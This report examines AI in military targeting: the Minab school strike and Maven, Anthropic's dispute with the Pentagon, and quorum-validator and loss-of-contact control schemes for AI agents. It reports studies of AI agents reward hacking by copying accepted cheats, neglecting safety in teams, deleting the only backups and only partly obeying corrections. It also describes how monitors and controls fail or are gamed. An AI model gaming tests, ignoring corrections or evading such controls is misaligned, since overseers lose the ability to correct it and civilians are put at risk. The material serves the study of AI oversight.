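More targets mean more mistakes, even if each reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose one target file in 1,000 contains a serious error that no reviewer will notice. An attack on 100 targets then has about a 10% chance of including at least one such error, and an attack on 1,000 targets has about a 63% chance. Planners had a military reason to accept that risk because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. A slower attack might have led to American deaths, or to Iranian civilian deaths in a longer war.

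### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

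According to the officials, an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the school as a Guard facility. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, so the targeting officials may have used images from before 2018 or failed to recognise the school.

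Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir's spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These staff were relying on a check that apparently did not exist, so they would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was sound, much as the lack of a reported fault had counted in favour of the Tornado's transponder.

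Until recently, the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams had provided another check, but Hegseth had cut several of them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site in Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and the team only gave advice, so the strike could go ahead without its consent.

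One person could not have checked all the targets, since ten minutes on each of 1,000 would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised questions about Minab, but it seems more likely to have done so than another look at the same file, because these reviews included mapping a target's civilian surroundings.

### What investigators have established

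The Pentagon has not published its investigation, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months by September. Much of the account above therefore relies on people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

The physical evidence points to an American strike. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* cites a weapons inspector who judged that all the fragments from the site appeared to come from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have. The article also quotes Cooper telling Congress in May that the school was on an "active" cruise missile base. There was a base next door, but the satellite images show walls and separate entrances that are hard to reconcile with his claim.

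Officials have given different accounts of AI's role. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, reports that the first internal findings denied that technology caused the misidentification and blamed a common "human error in wartime". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis, also reports that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg listed excessive reliance on AI among several causes.

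These accounts can all be true. The wrong entry in the database came first, and people could have acted on it without any AI, as the CIA did in 1999 when it mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for an arms agency. Reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake in 2026. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The reporting also does not show whether planners would have put the site on the first day's list without Maven's recommendation.

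In September a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. The mission found that US forces' failure to do everything feasible to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but does not show that anyone in the chain knew the building was a school. No court has ruled on the matter.

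Palantir has since added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. These functions will help most if they draw on evidence from outside the military database. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, mentions an idea from targeting experts to compare targets automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. This would be an easy source of separate evidence, but it would not help with a building that the maps also get wrong, and reviewers might come to treat a clean result as proof that a target is valid.

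### Control before the final approval

By the time a commander sees a target, other people and software have already determined which databases to connect, which objects to mark, which targets to rank first and how long the staff may spend on each. The commander can remove a target from the list but cannot tell from the list what it omits or whether a file is years out of date. Some critics therefore argue that people must exercise control well before the final approval.

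Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies this argument to Minab. According to the article, AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but it carried it into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. Witnesses raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

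The Pentagon's position, which an official gave to Bloomberg in June, is that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if this is accurate, it does not address what the witnesses said, because a commander can be in charge of a decision without having time to examine it. The Pentagon's revised doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use.

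Commanders have always chosen from options that other people prepared. In July 1995, staff in Sarajevo stopped the Dutch battalion's requests and so narrowed the choices of the generals above them without any software. But a general can ask a staff officer what was left out, and an inquiry can question that officer later. Doing the same with software requires a record of what it showed and to whom. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon faced questions about civilian deaths in strikes on Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played any part.

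Earlier control cannot replace the final approval either. A commander who sets lists and standards in advance cannot account for a bus that arrives at the target an hour later. But the commander can decide in the earlier stages how much attention each target will get. Suppose a headquarters has 12 qualified reviewers who can each work ten hours before an attack, and a proper check takes ten minutes. They can review 720 targets. A commander who wants to hit 1,000 must find more reviewers, postpone the other 280 or accept shorter checks. It would be better to make that choice openly, in advance, than to let the speed of the software determine it by default.

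### The software supplier as a would-be approver

A supplier can also try to limit what the military does with its software. Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language-model functions, which answer analysts' questions, look for patterns among thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. Palantir brought Claude to the government's classified networks in late 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to have its models there.

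Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the "any lawful use" wording from his January memo. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon still used its models in the war. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

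Anthropic doubts the reliability of current AI and also argues that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon argues that the armed forces cannot depend on software whose maker may refuse a lawful task. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC in November, "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, much broader restrictions than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

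The contract terms worked like a national caveat. They ruled out two kinds of use in advance and gave Anthropic no say over any particular strike. By contrast, a model's refusal during an operation acts like a veto. The Pentagon argued that such a refusal could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the court relied on two incidents. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

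Commanders have good reason to worry that a model might refuse a task during a battle, but testing can reveal many refusals beforehand. A refusal is about as dangerous whether it comes from a supplier's principles or from poor training. The risk of refusals more clearly supports a rule that no operation should depend on one model than a rule excluding a supplier from all military work.

Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would clearly have applied to the strike on Minab. People approved the target, and the missiles flew to the place they had chosen. Palantir's software was much closer to that decision, but the company was not asking for a veto and says checking the intelligence was never its job.

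### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One law covers the risk that an adversary might compromise a system. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under that law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The other law covers the risk that "any person" might compromise a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of that law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before excluding Anthropic, but considered the error harmless.

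On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026) thought it likely to take the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion meanwhile stays in force. Michael said in the November interview that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

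The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any one supplier. Michael has said that it will never again rely on a single model, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Spare models improve reliability, since one company's outage or refusal would no longer stop the work. But if staff can take a refused request to another model, they will need only one supplier's agreement, unless a record of the refusal stays with the request.

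## Software validators that vote on an AI agent's action

The Pentagon wants spare AI models so that it can switch when one fails or refuses. A force could also use several models as checks, and let an AI agent act only when enough of them approve. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes this for agents that manage cloud computing systems. The paper specifies who votes, how the votes add up and what happens when a vote fails, and it reports tests of a prototype.

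In one example, an agent has to free space on a backup disk and finds a folder called "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and orders their deletion, but the folder holds the only copies that could restore the database. Ordinary access controls let the command through because it is valid and the agent has permission to delete files.

### From proposal to gate

Under the scheme, the agent cannot change anything itself. It submits a *contract* listing the resources it wants to change, the exact operations, and conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as "at least one backup volume exists". It attaches a signed log of what it observed and why it proposes the change. A control system then picks a panel of two, four or seven *validators*, which are AI models with assigned roles such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Each validator works in isolation, can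 read evidence but not act on it, and returns a signed vote. If the votes satisfy the quorum rule, a gate, which is the only component that can make changes, carries out the contract.

The size of the panel depends on a consequence score *R* between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

*B* is the share of the system affected, *P* the level of privilege the change needs, *I* how irreversible it is, *D* how sensitive the data are and *U* how incomplete the evidence is. The Greek letters are scaling factors. Because the formula takes the largest term instead of the average, an irreversible change scores high even if it affects very little of the system. If every scaling factor is 1 and a deletion's largest term is its irreversibility, at 0.9, the deletion scores 0.9 when the evidence is complete and 0.95 when *U* is 0.5.

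Each approving vote is worth an assurance score multiplied by the validator's weight, which reflects its reliability in that field. The control system calculates the assurance score mainly from the validator's past record, so a validator cannot raise it by sounding confident. The total must reach a threshold that rises with *R*. The panel must also mix model families and roles, and no two members' past errors may be too closely correlated.

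### Dissent, silence and expired votes

A rejection does not lower the approval total. Suppose four validators each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5. If three approve with assurance scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 2.6 and the change passes, even though the fourth voted against it. However, a validator whose role is critical to that kind of change, such as the backup reviewer for a deletion, can veto it if its assurance score is high enough. Otherwise, its rejection has the same effect as any other validator's.

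The written rule requires a valid signed vote from every selected validator, so a validator that never answers blocks a change that it could not have blocked with an ordinary no vote. But He and Yu's discussion of delays refers to waiting for "enough" responses, so the prototype may be more lenient. In their tests, a call to a validator timed out after 20 seconds, and a validator that replied in the wrong format got up to two more tries.

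If an action doesn't get enough votes, the system stays as it was and the control system logs the failure for administrators. If no sufficiently varied panel exists, the control system must reject the contract or pass it to someone else, and may not improvise one. He and Yu also want an emergency override that only people can use, with strong authentication and a later audit.

Votes also expire. A counter goes up whenever the relevant part of the system changes, and the gate rejects votes that carry an old number. This keeps an approval from being used after circumstances change, provided the system detects the change.

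### What the tests found

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios, set aside 100 to calibrate the validators and tested on the rest, running each scenario five times.

| Check on the agent | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules without AI | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full scheme | 0.3% | 3.1% |
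| Full scheme without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full scheme without the diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full scheme with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The panel that used one model did no better than an agent checking itself, although it had as many members as the full scheme. Specialised roles mattered more than the diversity rules. Validators with generic instructions approved about 50 times as many unsafe changes as specialised validators did, and refused about five times as many safe ones. The median delay was 1.45 seconds for a panel of two and 4.12 seconds for a panel of seven.

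The 0.3% amounts to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. He and Yu wrote the scenarios from templates and labelled them themselves, and the unsafe ones are administrative blunders, with no attempts to trick the validators. An agent reviewing its own work is also a weak baseline. They did not test one specialist reviewer using a different model, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit comes from voting and how much from having a competent second reviewer. The headline figures also leave out the ambiguous scenarios, where evidence is missing and a careful validator should refuse or ask for more.

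### Machines that stop and machines that lie

He and Yu take the term "quorum" from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines can act as one. Much of that field concerns a trade-off between giving only correct answers and always giving an answer, which Gilbert and Lynch (2012) review in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*.

Suppose that up to *f* of *n* machines may stop working. The others must be able to decide without them, so *n* − *f* votes must be enough. Any two groups of that size must share at least one machine, which will not vote both ways, so that they cannot make opposite decisions. This requires 2(*n* − *f*) to be greater than *n*, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. For example, a system needs five machines to tolerate two that stop.

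A hacked machine might tell one group yes and the other no. The groups must then share at least *f* + 1 machines, so that at least one of the shared machines is honest. That requires 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* to be at least *f* + 1, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. Tolerating two hacked machines therefore takes at least seven machines in total.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved the same limit in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), using a story about a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. With a fourth general, the honest ones can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

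"The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves that validators can cope with any number of traitors if nobody can forge their signed messages. But the proof assumes that every message arrives and that a validator can tell when one is missing. A jammer breaks both assumptions, so a force that uses signatures still needs the extra machines.

He and Yu's scheme instead avoids double votes by sending every vote to a single gate, which they assume is honest. If each drone carried its own gate, a hacked validator could again send a yes vote to one drone and a no vote to another.

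These thresholds guarantee only that the honest machines do the same thing. As He and Yu point out, such a system would copy the deletion of the last backup to every machine.

### Five command posts, split three and two

Suppose five command posts keep a shared record of the targets that drones may attack, and any change to it needs three votes. The record lists a launcher as approved. Jamming then splits the network, with posts A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other. Allied troops move up the road, and A, B and C vote to withdraw the approval. A drone on the same side as D and E then checks whether it may still strike.

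D's copy of the record still shows the approval, but D and E are receiving no messages from A, B and C, so D can't tell whether those three have withdrawn it. If D confirms the approval, it may contradict a valid withdrawal. If it waits for the link to return, the launcher may drive away. A different quorum would change where this problem occurs but not remove it.

| Votes needed out of five | Posts A, B and C | Posts D and E |
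|---|---|---|
| Two | Can decide | Can decide, perhaps the opposite |
| Three | Can decide | Must wait |
| Four, needed if one post may lie | Must wait | Must wait |

The split has also used up the two failures that five machines can tolerate. If C now loses power, A and B must wait as well.

Making votes expire would not help D, because the counter that invalidates old votes increases on the other side of the split. A time limit on the approval would help. If the approval lapsed after ten minutes, the drone would stop relying on it without having to receive a message, but until then it could still strike while the troops were on the road.

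### What the CAP theorem covers

The choice facing D is an instance of the *CAP theorem*, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, although *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that researchers had known of the trade-off since the 1970s. Gilbert and Lynch state it for a service storing a value that users can read or change. If the network can lose messages, no such service can both behave like a single machine handling one request at a time (consistency) and guarantee an answer to every request (availability). Designers cannot rule out a partition, which is a split in the network, so they must choose between consistency and availability.

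The CAP theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. Consistency means that all answers match one shared record, even if that record is wrong. Availability means that every request eventually gets an answer, with no deadline, so a reply that reaches the drone an hour late still counts. The theorem doesn't apply to services that need no coordination. For example, if a no-strike list never changes during a mission, each drone can check its own copy and answer correctly.

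Designers can also make the choice separately for each part of a system. During a split, a network could keep sharing vehicle sightings, even if some are out of date, but refuse new permissions to attack without a majority. It could also let any post, however isolated, order the drones it can reach to hold fire. If that order contradicts the other posts, the result is a missed action rather than a wrong approval.

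### How many opinions a panel holds

The thresholds for machines that stop or send false messages assume a given number of failures, but language models often fail together. Researchers therefore convert a panel of models into an equivalent number of independent votes with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

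In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product descriptions for online shops.

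| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five smaller open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same skill would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting votes by accuracy, as He and Yu do, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. A panel can still beat every one of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did, but Kohli's roughly matched its best judge on one test and did worse on two others.

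Using models from different companies may not make validators much less correlated. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as correlated as three of Google's. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but adding weaker models can make the panel's vote less accurate. When five weaker models joined six leading ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

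He and Yu simulated how correlated errors affect their own scheme. The rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with unrelated errors to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% when errors were fully correlated. The correlation of 0.56 for the three leading models would put the rate at around 1%, if the two correlations are comparable. That is still low, but the scheme's limit on correlation could rule out such a panel for the most serious actions, leaving the control system without validators to approve them.

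The limit also applies only between validators, not between a validator and the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. It does so more for models from its own company. A force should therefore pick validators that err differently from the proposing agent as well as from one another.

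Models are also poor at signalling doubt. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult medical cases, and a majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. No system said it was unsure, asked for better images or declined to answer on any case it failed. This supports He and Yu's decision to base assurance scores on past records, though a validator's good record on routine changes may not predict much about how it will handle a decoy.

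### Agents that leave safety to others

Two studies from November 2026 examined agents that work together, which behave differently from the same agents alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs down, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

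Teams of agents built programs that missed more patients than those built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower, and with two other models the share was 35 or 36 points lower. The gap was small for the two weakest models, but on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

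Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for news articles. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, because each coder did its own part and left the whole program to someone else.

Telling every coder that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. Neither did a group chat or reviewers who had to approve each piece of work, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed the safety of the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

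He and Yu's validators resemble a safety lead in having named roles, but they judge one proposal at a time and can only vote, which makes them more like the reviewers who did not reliably help. Ten proposals that are each harmless might together strip a position of its defences. Someone has to be responsible for the combined effect and have the power to stop or reverse the changes.

### Cheating that spreads

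Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents copy one another's violations. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and were told not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

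Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that next saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked well until the system accepted a cheat, after which 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming.

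This complicates the advice to keep a record of refusals with each proposal, because other proposing agents may learn from the record how to phrase a bad request. A force could show refusals to approvers but hide them from proposers. The validators in He and Yu's work already operate in isolation, which should keep one validator's bad vote from influencing the next.

### On a military network

Several parts of the scheme would transfer well to military command. A targeting agent should not hold the power to fire, and a gate that checks signatures can enforce this better than a written instruction can. Scaling the panel to an action's consequences could give a routine move of a maintenance unit a smaller panel than the removal of a screening force an hour before an attack, if someone scores the two moves correctly. Expiring votes would stop a commander from acting on an outdated approval.

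Evidence would be the weakest part of this approach. Software can query a cloud system's state and count its backup volumes, but no query will establish whether a vehicle is a launcher or whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. Validators with different roles could still make the same error if they all read the same drone video. Missing evidence is normal in war, but He and Yu set it aside in their headline results. They also say they did not test safety-critical physical systems.

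A jammer can stop every vote if the validators run at headquarters. Validators on the drone can vote without a link, but they rely only on the drone's sensors, and an enemy who captures the drone may capture them too. Nearly every strike would also score as highly irreversible, so the drone would almost always need to run the largest panel.

An alliance must also decide who runs the system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish networks in which one organisation governs every agent from networks in which several organisations share rules and none can control the whole. He and Yu assume that a single control system registers validators and sets their weights. NATO's members would have to agree on who sets those weights, and a nation whose validator had a low weight and no veto would give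 up much of the control it now has over its own aircraft.

### When a vote stalls

A stalled vote can go to a person, who can draw on evidence that the validators lack. Human review takes time, needs a working link and tires the reviewers. To compare it with their own system, He and Yu assumed, without measuring, that it would take a median of 12 minutes and that one request in 20 would take 45 minutes or longer. Even the median is too long for a drone with five minutes of contact.

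Another solution is to give a senior approver more votes. Suppose post D in the five-post network has three votes and the others one each, with four of the seven needed to approve an action. After the split, D and E can act and the other three must wait. But an enemy can now block every decision by silencing D and one other post, where it used to take three posts, and can force a strike through by capturing those two. Extra votes also help only if the senior approver knows more than the others.

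The simplest solution is a default that needs no further messages. In the generals' story by Lamport and colleagues, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats. The default chosen by He and Yu is to leave the system unchanged, which is usually safe for a database that was working a minute ago. But a military unit that does nothing may be in growing danger, because the enemy keeps moving. Holding fire suits the drone over the road if the launcher is unlikely to fire soon, but it could be fatal for a battery with a missile heading toward it. A commander therefore has to choose the default for each kind of action in advance, along with any other limits on the mission.

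## Proposals for AI agents that lose contact with command

Jamming usually ends a small drone's mission. According to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, a drone that loses its link gives up its task, flies back to where it started or crashes, so an enemy can stop it without hitting it. A drone that carries on avoids that problem, but it may attack a target after its commander has changed their mind. Three proposals from 2026 set out what an isolated AI system may still do. All three are only designs. The closest real tests are flights in 2018 and 2019 in which DARPA cut drones off from their operators.

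### Check-ins, a budget and a score

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes rules for military AI agents that take their goals in ordinary language. Such an agent can misread an order, or acknowledge a correction without changing its behavior much. Sahoo therefore wants forces to measure how much control a commander has at each moment, instead of treating a human as either in the loop or out of it.

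In one proposal, the agent checks in at fixed intervals by sending an operator a short summary of its conclusions, actions so far and next steps, which the operator confirms or corrects. If the agent misses a check-in, or the operator cannot confirm the summary, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

The agent also has a budget for irreversible actions. Each action scores between 0, for something harmless such as reading a database, and 1, for something final such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. When the running total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask a person for new authority. This catches a series of small steps that each look acceptable alone. Groups of agents also share a budget.

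Finally, a control score draws on six measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agent's reading of its orders matches what the operators meant
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction
- how close its confidence in key judgements is to the operator's
- how much of its budget remains
- how recently it checked in
- what share of its group responds to commands and behaves consistently

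The score is the lowest of the six measures, so an agent that ignores corrections cannot make up for it by checking in on time. The score puts the agent on one of five levels. Sahoo does not specify how fast the check-in measure should fall. The last column of the table shows when a drone that lost its link just after a check-in would reach each level, assuming the measure drops steadily to zero over an hour.

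| Control score | Level | What the agent may do | Minutes after the last check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more check-ins and test commands | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only | 24 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect itself and hold position, with permission for each action | 36 |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down | 48 |

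If check-ins were due every 15 minutes, the drone would lose permission for irreversible actions at minute 15, nine minutes earlier than under the score.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the rules with eight surveillance drones that watch a contested river crossing and check in every 15 minutes. Each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25, so the group's budget would run out first if every drone spent more than about 3.

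| Minute | What happens | Score | Measure that sets the score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Response to corrections | Normal |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones become confident that a valuable target is nearby | 0.64 | Gap in confidence | Elevated |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere | 0.58 | Gap in confidence | Restricted |
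| 33 | The commander resets that drone's assessment of the target and flags the false feed to all eight | 0.71 | Budget left | Elevated |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone at a check-in | 0.86 | Not broken down | Normal |

This scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, and Sahoo chose every number in it. Some of these choices make a large difference. The drone that made only 40% of the ordered change scores 0.67 for its response, because Sahoo divides the 40% by a target of 60%. That score is too high to trigger the commander's dashboard alert about corrections, which is set at 0.6. The group dropped to Restricted only because the gap in confidence had also widened. At minutes 0 and 33, the scenario uses the measured response without dividing it. Doing the same at minute 28 would give 0.40, on the edge of Minimal.

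The last step has a different problem. Spending is cumulative, so the budget measure cannot rise from 0.71 to at least 0.86 unless the commander grants more budget, and the scenario does not mention a grant.

No drone misses a check-in and every correction arrives, so the scenario never tests a lost link. If the enemy had jammed the drones at minute 22, just before planting the false target, the commander could not have seen the three drones' confidence rise or told them to ignore the target. The drones would have kept their full freedom until they missed the check-in at minute 30. If they were armed, they could attack in those seven minutes, whereas surveillance drones might only waste the time.

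The budget would not necessarily prevent that. If each strike added 1 to the total, an armed drone with a budget of 5 could strike twice and still be at the Elevated level. A third strike would lower the drone's score to 0.4 and restrict it to reversible actions. Sahoo's rule checks the total only after adding the latest action, so a commander who wanted no strikes without fresh consent would have to set the budget below 1 and also block any action that would exceed it.

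### What an isolated drone can measure

Only two of the six measures, the time since the last check-in and the remaining budget, change in a useful way when a drone is out of contact. The others depend on corrections, test commands or the operator's stated confidence. Some are hard to measure even with a good link. To score how well an agent understood an order, testers must put a number on how far apart two meanings are. To score the gap in confidence, the operator must give a confidence figure for each key judgement during the mission. Sahoo lists calibration of the measures and the load on operators among the framework's limitations.

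Using the lowest of the six measures makes the score cautious but prone to false alarms. If each measure wrongly fell below 0.6 in 5% of cases, independently of the others, at least one would do so in about 26% of cases. Requiring six approvers to agree has a similar effect.

An enemy can exploit this by lowering a measure, which Sahoo calls *denial of governance*. The suggested defences include hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved limits, which would make it harder to fake just enough odd behaviour to trigger a restriction. They would not help against simple jamming, because a drone that cannot send its summary misses the check-in whatever the thresholds are.

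The restrictions themselves are harder to evade. When the score is low, a separate control layer removes tools from the agent, so the agent cannot reason its way around the rule. On a jammed drone, that layer has to be on board.

### A mission plan enforced by a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from legal authority instead of measurements. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture registers each AI system to an identified legal person, which for a military system is the defence organisation. A component called the *legal interlock* then checks each action against the system's orders before the system acts.

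A mission plan is one of those orders. A planner writes it in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs with rules that a machine can check. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. The rules take effect when an officer approves them, and the system records that officer as the person who set its scope. Like a British prime minister's letter to a submarine commander, the plan contains a decision made before contact failed, but the plan is applied by a chip, which cannot use its own judgement.

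The worked example is a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft flies through mountains where planners expect the link to drop. A chip in the aircraft checks every manoeuvre against four rules and blocks any that breaks them. Once contact returns, the command end checks the aircraft's records against two more rules. If contact never returns, the aircraft's authority still ends at the limits in the plan. The planner must allow for the flight home, because a chip that blocked every manoeuvre after the deadline would make the aircraft crash.

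For the drone over the road, the limits might be 20 kilometres of road, 45 minutes and mobile missile launchers. The chip can check the time against its own clock. Its check of the area is only as accurate as the drone's navigation, and an enemy who jams the radio may also falsify satellite positions. It can check the class of target only by the label from the drone's software, so a crane lorry labelled "launcher" would pass all three checks.

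Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. The commander and legal officer must still judge whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. The interlock also does not constrain anything the drafter forgot to include. If the plan does not mention buses, for example, the interlock will not stop an attack when a bus pulls up.

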